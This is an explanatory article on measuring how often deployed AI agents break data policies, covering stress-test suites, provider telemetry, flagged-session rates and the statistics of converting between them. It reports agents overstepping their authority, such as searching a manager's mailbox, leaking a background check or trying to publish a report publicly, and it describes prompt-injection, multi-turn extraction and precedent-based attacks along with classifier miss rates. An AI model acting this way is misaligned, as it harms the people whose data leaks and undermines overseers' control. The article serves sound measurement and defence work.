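# How Often Deployed AI Agents Break Data Policies: Estimating Real Rates from Tests, Logs and Incident Reports

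## What counts as a violation, and out of how many

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an AI agent as a language model equipped with tools, the software connections that let it run code, query other programs or send messages. Organisations now give agents access to mailboxes, customer databases and shared files, and the agents sometimes break rules about who may see, use or receive the data. Researchers have built tests that provoke such violations, and in many of those tests agents fail often. Estimating how often they fail in ordinary work is a separate problem, which requires a count of violations and a measure of the work in which they occurred. Researchers define both in different ways.

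### An office agent and its rules

Suppose staff at a company that installs and repairs boilers use an office agent with three tools, which let it look up customer records, read and send email, and open or share files on the company's shared drive. An employee asks it to tell a customer when the engineer is coming. The agent looks up the customer, opens the engineers' rota on the drive and sends an email. Each of those actions is a tool call, so this request takes three calls. Matching a year of invoices against payments might take several hundred. A turn is one request plus everything the agent does before it replies, and a session is a whole conversation, from the first request to the last reply.

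A data policy is a rule about which data an agent may access, use, keep or share, and with whom. The boiler company's policies come from law, from its contracts with manufacturers and from its own rules, such as one that only managers may read personnel files. Users can also set policies, for example when an employee tells the agent to stay out of her inbox. A violation is an agent action that breaks a data policy in force at the time, whether or not it causes harm.

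Regulators apply the same rules whether a person or an agent does the work. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) gives the example of booking an employee's trip, which raises the same questions about purpose and necessity whether an office assistant, a travel agency or an AI agent does it. The UK regulator (ICO) adds in *Data protection and privacy risks* that the organisation remains responsible for how its agent uses personal information.

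### Four kinds of violation

Unauthorised access means opening data that the task gives the agent no authority to open, even if the agent is technically able to. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with no attacker involved. A user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record. The agent then queries private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox because the extra detail would improve the draft.

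An agent can use data for another purpose without accessing it improperly. Customers gave the boiler company their phone numbers so that engineers could reach them, so an agent that adds those numbers to a sales campaign is using them for a new purpose. Article 5 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) forbids further processing that is incompatible with the purpose of collection. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) examines a narrow form of this, in which an agent copies data that it legitimately holds into a request to a different service, and a record of the files it opened would look normal.

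The most familiar kind of violation is disclosure to the wrong recipient, who is often a colleague. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built the AgentCIScope privacy tests, describe an agent that had to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. It found a background check among the files and sent that too. The tests are based on contextual integrity, the theory that whether a flow of information is proper depends on the norms of its setting, including who receives it. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) explains that, by this standard, sending accurate data can still be a violation if it reaches the wrong person or goes against the consent of the person it describes.

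Keeping data too long breaks the storage limitation rule in the *General Data Protection Regulation*, which allows data that identify people to be kept only as long as the purpose requires. Suppose the office agent notes in its long-term memory that a customer is ill and needs heat urgently, and the note is still there two years later. AEPD also warns about activity logs, which can hold copies of the same data. These violations are hard to count because each begins on the day someone should have deleted the data, and no tool call marks that day. A deployer (the organisation that runs the agent) has to choose whether to count the stored item or the call that stored it.

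Other lists categorize violations differently. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint exercise of the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, found no settled taxonomy and drew up five categories of their own. Their "data minimization" category covers retrieving, retaining or exposing more data than the task needs, so it overlaps with most of the kinds above. They also note that one task can fall under several categories. If the office agent reads a manager's mailbox and quotes it to a customer, that is one incident but two violations, so anyone publishing a count should say which they are counting.

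The count also depends on where the rules come from. Cao and colleagues include implicit professional norms among the limits an agent can overstep. They used a language model to match each of their 3,911 designed oversteps to data protection and cybersecurity provisions in four jurisdictions, and ended up with a match for 2,525. Counting only violations of rules with a legal basis would therefore exclude about a third of what they treat as overreach.

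### Who erred, and whether the action took effect

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a case in which blame is hard to place. A user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is a headcount plan that only the personnel department and management may read, and which the department had stored there temporarily. The file name looks harmless and the drive gives no warning. The user did not know about the plan or had forgotten it, and the agent did as it was told, but sharing the folder was still a violation. The same request would have been fine a week earlier, before the plan was in the folder.

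In other cases the instruction was sound, but the agent went beyond it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safeguard for the company's coding agent, distinguishes overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but exceeds its authority to reach it, from honest mistakes, such as assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. The article also lists two other causes, a model pursuing its own goal and prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent reads.

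These causes should be counted separately because they vary with different things. User mistakes depend on how well staff know the rules and how well organized the shared drive is. Agent mistakes change when the provider, the company that develops and serves the model, releases a new version. Attacks depend on how many people send poisoned emails that month, and that number can go from none to thousands while the agent stays the same.

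Whatever its cause, a violation is attempted when the agent tries the action, blocked when a safeguard stops it, and completed when it takes effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode, which checks risky tool calls before they run, blocked the attempt. This counts as one attempted violation, one blocked and none completed. Without that safeguard, the same action would have leaked the report publicly. Attempts are therefore the better measure of how the agent behaves, while completed violations are the better measure of what happened to the data.

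*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reviews sessions after they end, so it can count completed violations but cannot prevent them. Blocking can raise the number of recorded attempts, because a blocked agent often tries again. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, so one session could add twenty attempts to the total.

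### From tool calls to sessions

The incidence rate is the number of violations divided by a stated amount of real traffic. What the denominator counts is the unit of exposure. Suppose the office agent commits one violation per 100,000 tool calls, and a session has 200 calls. If every call carries the same small chance p of a violation, independently of the others, then the chance that a session of k calls contains at least one is

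1 − (1 − p)^k = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200 ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%, one session in 500. The bracket is the chance that a single call is clean, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k calls are. The table extends the example, assuming ten turns per session, 250 sessions a year for each user and 1,000 sessions a day across the deployment.

| Unit of exposure | Tool calls in it | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
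|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| Turn | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| Session | 200 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| One user for a year | 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Whole deployment for a day | 200,000 | 2 | 86% |

Every row describes the same agent, so a deployer could truthfully report either that 99.999% of actions comply or that more than a third of users will have a violation within the year.

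The available data often determine which unit can be counted. Anthropic cannot reliably join separate requests from its customers' systems into sessions, so for that traffic it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls. It notes that this over-represents deployments that make many calls in sequence. A coding session of 200 calls and an email errand of five count equally when the unit is the session, but the coding session makes 98% of their combined calls. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sampled calls, but its share of deployments could be much smaller.

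The formula also assumes independence, which real traffic seldom has. Risk varies by situation. The invoice job may never open a restricted file, while every request to share the onboarding folder repeats the same breach. Guo and colleagues' results give a sense of the size of the effect, although their tasks are stress tests. Their best agent leaked protected data in 32.5% of tasks on a single run. If runs were independent and each had that chance of a leak, about 86% of tasks would have at least one leak in five runs. Repetition added only 4 to 19 percentage points across all the agents, so the share for this agent was at most 51.5%, because leaks kept recurring in some tasks and were rare in the rest.

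Calls within a session depend on one another too. In a case Wu and Gong constructed, an agent reads a document meant for partners, then a confidential quarterly report, and then emails an outside partner a summary of both. Reading either document is harmless by itself. The email is a violation because of what the agent read earlier, and someone who saw only that call might miss it.

Clustering lowers the share of sessions with a violation. If violations at the boiler company come in bursts of ten within a session, the rate is still one per 100,000 calls, but the share of affected sessions falls from one in 500 to one in 5,000. The expected number of violations per session is 200 × 0.00001 = 0.002 whether or not violations are independent, and the share of sessions with at least one violation cannot exceed that number. So 0.2% is best read as a ceiling. Converting a session rate to a call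 rate is riskier, because a report that 0.2% of sessions contained a violation does not show whether each had one or fifty.

A denominator can also include work in which nothing could have gone wrong. An opportunity is a situation in real traffic in which a given violation could occur. Baek and colleagues accounted for missing opportunities when they scored their tests. An agent that never sends an email cannot disclose anything in it, so they marked such criteria "NA", left them out of the safety score and tracked how often this happened. If one office session in 50 involves a restricted file, and all violations occur in those sessions, then a violation rate of 0.2% across all sessions is a rate of 10% across sessions with an opportunity. Both rates are correct, and the difference between them partly explains why stress-suite rates, which come from cases chosen for their difficulty, are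 so high.

### Severity, chance and faulty graders

Violations range from opening the wrong customer's record and closing it again to posting the whole customer database on a public website. Severity levels distinguish such events, so that a rate counts only those at or above a stated threshold. In its review of coding sessions, Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace scored 0, damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

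Three percentages in the same article are easy to misread without their definitions. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of all sessions since mid-May 2026 included a refusal by auto mode, counting refusals of harmless commands. The other two percentages cover only sessions from May and June that a safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Of these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, including destructive acts as well as leaks. Gusto's 10% can't be meaningfully ranked against the 6.3% because they count different events in different sets of sessions. Neither the 6.3% nor the 2.4% gives a base rate, meaning the incidence rate across all of a deployment's traffic, without the share of all sessions that the system flagged.

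The definition should also include the period, because usage changes. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic, and its longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. If longer turns contain more calls, the rate per turn can rise while the rate per call stays flat. Two deployers can compare their figures once each has stated what it counts as a violation, whether it counts attempted or completed violations, the unit, the dates and the lowest severity included.

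Even a well-defined rate is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives a range around it that allows for chance in which cases were sampled. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Anthropic tested its safeguard on 52 real overeager actions, and the safeguard missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. A larger sample would narrow the range but would not correct biased selection or wrong labels.

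Wrong labels come from the grader, the model or rule that decides whether an action was a violation. Its sensitivity is the share of true violations that it catches, here 83%. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, which Anthropic put at 0.4% of tool calls on its own internal traffic. False alarms accumulate over a session, just as violations do. At 0.4% per call, and again assuming independence, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. In 100,000 calls, there would be about 400 false alarms, compared with the office agent's single real violation, so a raw count of flags needs correction before it can serve as an incidence rate.

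## What stress tests measure

A stress-suite rate is the share of test cases in which an agent violates a policy. Customers, employees and attackers determine what real sessions contain, but a suite's designers choose its cases and have good reason to leave out the thousands of sessions in which nothing could go wrong.

### Building a suite

Most stress test designers write a policy, plant protected data where the agent will come across it, add pressure or an attacker, run the agent, and grade what it did. Guo and colleagues describe each step in detail for AgentCIScope.

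Their policy is a "contract" for each task, which lists the people involved, what the agent may tell them and what it must withhold. In the hiring case, the manager may learn the applicant's interview stage but not the contents of the background check. A language model drafts the contracts, and several checks then remove doubtful items. In one check, a model judges each protected item from the viewpoint of someone who distrusts organisations with personal data, someone who weighs costs against benefits and someone who rarely worries about privacy. An item stays only if the model judges that sharing it would be wrong from all three viewpoints. A human reviewer later agreed with 94.3% of the protected labels in a sample of 50 tasks. The tested agent never sees the contract, so it has to infer that it must withhold the contents of the background check. A deployer that states such rules in the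 agent's instructions could see a different rate.

Next, a language model places each protected value in a document that the agent needs to open for the task, beside information that the agent is supposed to use. The note about the background check, for example, is in the same papers as the applicant's interview results. Almost every test case therefore contains an opportunity for a violation.

The tests put pressure on the agent by rewording the request. In the hiring case, the original instruction was to write a short email on where each candidate stands. In the test version, the instruction is to write text that the manager can paste straight into his notes, quoting the source for anything that affects a candidate's standing. Neither version mentions the background check. Guo and colleagues drew ten such patterns, which they call leakage skills, from pilot runs in which agents had leaked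 data. In other patterns, the request is for a complete record, a reusable template or concrete examples with names. Real colleagues make requests like these, but not every time they write to an assistant.

Guo and colleagues then ran 12 agents through 936 tasks five times each, for 56,160 runs, in working copies of email, calendar and document programs filled with invented data. A language model graded each run against the contract and had to identify any leaked value, where it went and at which step it leaked. The model's grades matched those of human annotators on 46 of 50 sampled tasks. Some violations can be graded more simply. *The Claws in Plain Sight* only had to search the agent's output for four known values.

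### Selecting cases on past failure

AgentCIScope includes only tasks in which a surrogate agent leaked protected data. Guo and colleagues selected them by first running every candidate task on the surrogate, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, a framework that connects a model to its tools. The reported leak rates therefore apply only to the selected tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, leaked in 32.5% of them, and the worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework, leaked in 94.4%.

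Such a filter can change a rate substantially. Suppose, for example, that designers write 1,000 candidate tasks and keep only the 100 in which the surrogate leaks. A new agent leaks in 40 of those 100, and would also have leaked in 18 of the 900 discarded tasks. Its leak rate is 40% on the suite but 5.8% across all the candidates, which were themselves written to be difficult.

The filter also affects comparisons between agents. It may discard tasks that the surrogate handled well but another agent would have failed, so an agent that shares the surrogate's weaknesses tends to look worse than it should. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a suite of multi-turn attacks, calls for similar caution because its designers calibrated it with GPT-family models, which may have influenced the weaknesses it covers.

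Filtering makes sense if the aim is to find failures and tell agents apart, because a task that no agent fails costs money to run and does neither. But it also makes the overall rate depend heavily on which tasks remain in the suite. Across the 12 agents in AgentCIScope, average leakage was 84.7% for personal preferences and 17.1% for credit card details. Adding more tasks about preferences would raise every agent's overall rate even if the agents didn't change.

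### How design choices move the rate

Agents can leak data at high rates even without an attacker. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an agent gathers material and passes it on to a colleague or an outsider. Each task normally included four entries the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. Nine models disclosed at least one sensitive entry in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only 53% of the information recipients needed, so it may have leaked less partly because it shared less information overall.

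Fu and colleagues then varied the conditions for one model, GPT-5, while keeping the kind of work the same. Its violation rate was 27.8% in the standard version and rose as they increased the number of entries of each kind from one to 12. The rate nearly doubled when the user tried to help by listing sources to consult but hadn't checked them for sensitive material.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* kept the task fixed and varied the pressure and the policy. The agent had to draft a product offer for an invented customer, and the policy barred it from including the customer's age, gender, income bracket or occupation. The pressure ranged from empty form fields to a memo in which a supposed compliance lead overrode the rules. The study ran each combination of six pressure levels and four policy levels once on each of five models. Protected data appeared in 60 of the 120 sessions.

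That 50% is an average over conditions that the researchers chose to run equally often. The agent leaked in 20 of 30 sessions when it saw no privacy rule, and in 8 of 30 when its instructions named the forbidden fields, gave the purpose and put the rule above any memo. Across all 90 sessions with a stated rule, it leaked in 40. The same experiment could therefore have produced an overall rate of 67% or 27%, depending on the policies included. The researchers captured the output before any tool ran, so these are attempted violations. They also counted 11 responses with no readable output as clean. Ten of those came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest leak rate at 20.8%; the rate among its readable responses was 36%. The researchers warn against treating any of these figures as leakage rates for a population of users.

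*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) introduces Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage (CMPL), a method for testing whether an attacker can get an agent to leak private information over a conversation. In one scenario, a hospital's agent holds a patient's records and a list of which items it may reveal, and another model poses as an insurance verifier. The attacking model plans an approach, asks a plausible question, and revises its plan after each answer, for up to 100 turns. A third model, which is given the protected information, checks after each turn whether the agent has revealed it.

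The most successful adversary obtained the family medical history of 15 of 20 patients, or 75%. A single-turn attack from earlier work succeeded in 15% of cases. With an ordinary user, the agent completed its task in two to five turns and leaked nothing. Das and colleagues also kept the hospital's agent the same while changing the model behind an adversary that planned several steps ahead. That adversary's success rate was 55% with a model of 8 billion parameters, 65% with 32 billion and 90% with 70 billion. The models are old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but a rate measured under attack still depends on how good the attacker is.

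Even an agent's own earlier decisions can affect whether it breaks a policy. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied small models that check requests from a larger model in the cloud. In one task, the small model deletes old files but must keep any under a legal hold, an order to preserve them. The researchers compared two queues of ten files that differed only in the third file, which was either an ordinary file or one whose hold had been lifted, which the agent was allowed to delete. The seventh file in both queues was still on hold.

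Across this and two similar tasks, the most affected model committed the later violation in 84 of 1,536 runs (5.5%) after an ordinary item and in 813 (53%) after the correct precedent. The rate rose in all 13 models tested, though only slightly in some. The effect also appeared with disclosures. In a modified version of a published system that links local and cloud models, one small model sent out a restricted value in 53% of sessions, and in 79% when it had first given two correct answers about shareable values. Nobody was attacking the agent, and every step before the violation was correct. Sorting sessions only by the request in which the violation occurred would put both queues in the same category and hide a tenfold difference.

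### Two outside tests of auto mode

Some tests measure the agent and a safeguard together, or the safeguard alone. In August 2026 Anthropic published results from two outside groups that tested Claude Code's auto mode.

Trajectory Labs tested agents with 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have led to harm such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, though a small success rate is still possible. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's Codex with a comparable automatic review.

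Two details limit what the zero result shows about auto mode. The attacks were tuned on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, not the models under test. And when Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's latest models without auto mode or permission checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which left little for auto mode to stop. Later the same month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by his account, works 80% of the time. Both results can be true because each applies only to the attacks tested.

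Apollo Research, a UK safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and measured how many auto mode's classifier missed. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested again, this time including attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Among these unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of the ones it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Across both shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

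Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", since the attacks were designed to find weaknesses and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real miss rate is not necessarily lower, because a blatant attack may be easier to recognise than an agent's well-meant overreach. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, the classifier missed 17%. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands that the researchers had slipped into the testers' sessions. The tests may have used different versions of the classifier, which could also explain some of the differences between these figures, but a miss rate should still be reported with a description of the cases tested.

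A miss rate is not an incidence rate either, because the number of sessions affected also depends on how many contain an attack.

### From a suite rate to an incidence rate

A simple formula connects the two kinds of rate. Sort all N sessions in a deployment into situations, so that each session belongs to exactly one. Let N_s be the number of sessions in situation s, and V_s the number of those with at least one violation. The incidence rate is the sum of all the V_s divided by N. Multiplying and dividing each term by N_s gives

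incidence = Σ (N_s / N) × (V_s / N_s) = Σ w_s × v_s

Here w_s is the share of sessions in situation s, and v_s is the violation rate in that situation. A test suite's violation rate has the same form, Σ q_s × v_s, where q_s is the share of test cases that the designers gave to situation s.

Suppose a suite consists entirely of requests to share a folder that contains a restricted file, and the agent commits a violation in 50% of them. If 0.1% of real sessions involve such a request, these requests lead to violations in 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 0.05%, of all sessions, which is 50 in every 100,000. The full incidence rate also includes violations in the rest of the traffic, as in this invented breakdown for the boiler company.

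| Situation | Share of sessions | Violation rate within it | Contribution to incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a folder that contains a restricted file | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Emailing a customer whose record contains a private note | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| All other work | 94.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Whole deployment | 100% | – | 0.16% |

A suite with equal numbers of all three cases would give a violation rate of about 17%, although the deployment's rate is 0.16%. The shared folders have 25 times the violation rate of the customer emails, but the emails cause twice as many violations because they are 50 times as common. Designers looking for failures would be tempted to drop the emails and keep the folders.

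Designers of test suites rarely weight their cases to match real use. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with tools, the number of runs for each type of attack depends on how many scenarios it can apply to. Two types of injection had the most runs, 176 each, because of how the scenarios were written, not because of how often criminals use those methods. *ClashBench* (2026), which examines agents that destroy or take over resources that other processes are using, explicitly instructs readers to treat it as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often incidents happen.

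Replacing the suite's weights with real ones requires data on real traffic. It also assumes that v_s is the same in the test and in the deployment. This may not hold, because Fu and colleagues found that the rate for one kind of office task changed with the number of sensitive entries and the wording of the request. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Defining situations more narrowly helps, for example by separating folders with one restricted file from folders with ten. But fewer real sessions then match each definition, which makes each situation's share of real traffic harder to estimate.

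*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the real failure rate unless there is some reason to believe that the test cases represent real use. All the failures might occur in situations that are common in real use but rare or missing in the test suite.

Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Similarity scores were about 0.18 between prompts within the test sets and about 0.06 between those prompts and the real queries. The comparison used chat prompts rather than agent sessions. The real queries also came from ordinary use, so the test sets may be more similar to real attacks than to everyday requests. A suite rate can therefore be far above the incidence rate, as in the boiler company's case, but it need not be.

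### What suites do well

Stress tests are useful for failures that are too rare and too serious to wait for. If the boiler company's agent posts the customer database publicly in one session per million, the company would wait almost three years on average to see it happen at 1,000 sessions a day. A test suite can create the conditions for that failure in an afternoon. Reproducing it once proves that the agent is capable of it, as Kaur points out, though a long run of clean results would not prove the agent incapable. Developers can also use the failing case to check a repair, as Anthropic did with Apollo's attacks.

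High failure rates also mean that comparing models takes fewer test cases. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model. The same calculation gives about 55 cases per model for a fall from 50% to 25%, and about 4.7 million sessions per model for a fall from one violation in 100,000 sessions to one in 200,000. A developer choosing between two versions of an agent before release usually doesn't have that many sessions to study.

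Which model does better may still depend on the mix of cases. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaked in all six sessions without a visible rule and in none of the six with the strictest rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of six under both conditions. Six sessions per condition are very few, but if the pattern held, a deployer that writes strict instructions would prefer the DeepSeek model, and one that writes none would prefer Claude. The software around the model matters too. Guo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, about 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code, so comparing complete agents is safer than comparing models.

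Testers can also use suites to look for attacks that nobody has yet tried on real users. Logs contain only past attempts. Das and colleagues found that an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal can succeed where a fixed list of prompts fails. However, *Adaptive Adversaries* notes that a language model used as the attacker may refuse to carry out strategies that a human tester would pursue. Most of the paper's results for the newest models also rest on five runs per combination, and it cautions that zero successes in so few runs do not guarantee robustness.

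### When attackers choose the situation

The weights in the formula change slowly for honest mistakes. The number of employees who ask to share a folder depends on the company's work, and last month's figure is a fair guide to next month's. But attackers look for a situation with a high violation rate and then create it more often.

If an email makes an agent leak data 80% of the time but appears in only one session per million, it contributes 0.00008% to the incidence rate, and an analyst might reasonably leave it out. If someone then publishes the method and others copy it until the email reaches 1% of sessions, its contribution rises to 0.8%, ten thousand times as much. The upper limit depends on how many sessions involve reading outside material. If one in five does, the email could in principle cause leaks in 16% of all sessions.

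Attackers can also exploit weaknesses that first appear by accident. Tian and colleagues assumed that the cloud model did not arrange its requests to cause a violation, but they note that a model could exploit the precedent effect by deliberately placing a permitted item before a restricted one. It could also repeat the request. When the researchers sent the same request in ten fresh sessions, the most affected model released the restricted item at least once in 75% of cases after a correct precedent, compared with 18% without one.

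Publicity can also lower the violation rate, because providers fix weaknesses once they know about them. The number of sessions affected depends on how quickly providers fix a weakness compared with how quickly attackers copy the method. Past frequencies are therefore a reasonable basis for estimating accidental violations. For attacks, a deployer would do better to state the success rate of each known method and the share of sessions an attacker could reach, then calculate the incidence for several levels of attack.

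## What providers can see in their own traffic

Weighting test results by real use requires knowing what real use looks like. The provider has the widest view, because every request customers send to its service passes through its computers. It can collect telemetry (records of use that its systems make while a product runs) from thousands of organisations at once. But it knows much less than each customer about the rules that customer's agent is supposed to follow.

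### From a tool call to a percentage

When the boiler company's office agent emails a customer about an engineer's visit, the company's software first sends a request to the provider's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. The request contains the company's standing instructions to the agent and the conversation so far. The model returns a tool call with the recipient's address and the text of the email, and the company's software then sends the email.

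When an AI agent sends an email, the model's provider can log the request to the model and its reply, but the email leaves from the customer's system. Anthropic, for example, cannot determine whether the financial trades that Claude orders through the API are executed. Provider logs are therefore better evidence of attempted violations than of completed ones.

Privacy law, contracts and users' own choices limit which logs analysts may study. They sample the eligible logs. A random sample lets them estimate how common something is across all eligible calls, but if they sample only calls that a safety system has flagged, their percentages apply only to flagged traffic.

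A grader labels each item in the sample. Providers tend to use a model for this, since people can't read a million tool calls. The grader can read the email and the conversation that led to it, but it can't look up the drive's access settings or check what the customer consented to. It would probably find no violation in Wu and Gong's onboarding folder, because nothing in the request or the file names showed that one of the files was restricted.

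Finally, analysts add up the labels and publish totals, usually for groups large enough to conceal individual customers.

### A million tool calls

For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 API tool calls and had Claude label each one after reading it with the preceding instructions and conversation. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. It classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% as having a human involved in some way.

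With so many calls, sampling error is small. If the calls were independent, a 95% interval around the 0.8% would run from about 0.78% to 0.82%. Wrong labels are a bigger concern. When the researchers checked a set of labels by hand, Claude's labels of "no human involved" were nearly always correct, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. For instance, a transcript can contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. The researchers therefore treat their estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, although some customers may review an agent's work later in systems that the provider can't see. Humans were involved in an estimated 67% of calls for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest.

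None of these percentages is a violation rate. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which the boiler company's agent properly sends many times a day. An agent that reads a manager's mailbox without permission breaks a policy but alters nothing, so a grader could reasonably call that action reversible. The 0.8% is closer to a measure of how often agents have the opportunity to do permanent harm, since it includes the calls in which a mistaken disclosure couldn't be undone.

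The figure is also a share of calls. Anthropic cannot group calls into sessions, and the share of sessions could be very different. For example, if half of all sessions were coding jobs of 200 calls with no irreversible actions, and the other half were errands of five calls that each ended in an email, only one call in 205, or about 0.5%, would be irreversible, but half of all sessions would contain an irreversible action. Analysts who see only single calls would also miss violations that depend on what the agent did earlier, as in Wu and Gong's emailed summary.

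Some of the traffic probably came from tests rather than real work. The cluster of calls with the highest average risk involved writing hidden code to steal API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were evaluations, but its labels do not separate tests from real use. Including tests can greatly inflate the measured rate of a rare event, even if it has little effect on the rate of a common one. If 50 calls in a million look like data theft and 40 of them are tests, the apparent rate is five times the real one.

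A call can also get a high risk score without anyone breaking a rule. The cluster of calls that retrieved patients' medical records on request had an average risk of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. If the requests came from clinicians looking after those patients, the whole cluster could be free of violations. The researchers didn't define each level of the scale, and they recommend using the scores to compare actions, not as absolute measurements.

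Averages can also hide violations. If a cluster had 1,000 calls, with ten at risk 10 and the rest at risk 1, its mean would be only 1.09. One actual low-risk cluster, with a mean of 1.7, consisted of agents that gathered information and sent it to people in meeting reminders, where it could plausibly reach the wrong recipient. Anthropic also leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers, so a serious problem at a single company would not appear.

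The study is still the broadest published picture of what agents do across many organisations, and information like its breakdown by domain could replace a test designer's weights. To measure violations, a provider needs longer records and a grader that checks for harm.

### Rates among flagged sessions

Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish because Claude Code is its own product. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, scoring the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (level 7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also had the higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

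Grading whether a user explicitly requested the harm separates harm the user ordered from harm the agent caused on its own, but an analysis restricted to unrequested harm misses some violations of data policy. If an employee at the boiler company asks for a colleague's personnel file and the agent fetches it, the agent has broken the rule that only managers may read such files. The analysis would leave that session out because the employee requested the file.

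To turn either percentage into a base rate, an analyst needs to know how many sessions the pipeline flagged and how much harm it missed. Let f be the share of sessions flagged, h the share of flagged sessions with serious harm, and u the share of unflagged sessions with such harm. Then

base rate = f × h + (1 − f) × u

Anthropic published h for each mode, but not f or u. As a hypothetical example, if its pipeline flagged 1% of all auto mode sessions, the flagged sessions would contribute 0.01 × 0.024 = 0.00024, or 2.4 harmful sessions in every 10,000. If the pipeline flagged 5%, they would contribute 12 in every 10,000.

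Both figures leave out harm in unflagged sessions, which could easily be the larger part. If f is still 1% and just one unflagged session in 1,000 contained serious harm, these sessions would add 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099, or 9.9 per 10,000 sessions, bringing the total to 12.3 per 10,000. A flagged session would still be 24 times as likely as an unflagged one to contain serious harm, but four-fifths of the seriously harmful sessions would be unflagged.

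### Why the two modes are hard to compare

The pipeline may not have flagged both modes in the same way, and people may have used them for different work. We therefore can't ignore the base rates and conclude that auto mode reduces serious harm by more than half.

The table shows how flagging alone could change the result. It assumes 100,000 sessions in each mode and, for simplicity, no harm in unflagged sessions. The counts are invented, but the percentages in the fourth column are Anthropic's.

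| Mode | Flagged sessions | Flagged sessions with serious harm | Share of flagged sessions | Harmful sessions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% | 63 |
| Auto mode, if the pipeline flags it more often | 2,625 | 63 | 2.4% | 63 |
| Auto mode, if the pipeline flags it less often | 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 12 |

If the pipeline flags auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes are equally harmful. The pipeline could flag auto mode more often if it reacts to risky attempts that auto mode then blocks, because many flagged sessions would contain an attempt but no harm. If it flags auto mode sessions half as often, auto mode is about five times safer than manual approval, a bigger advantage than the published percentages suggest.

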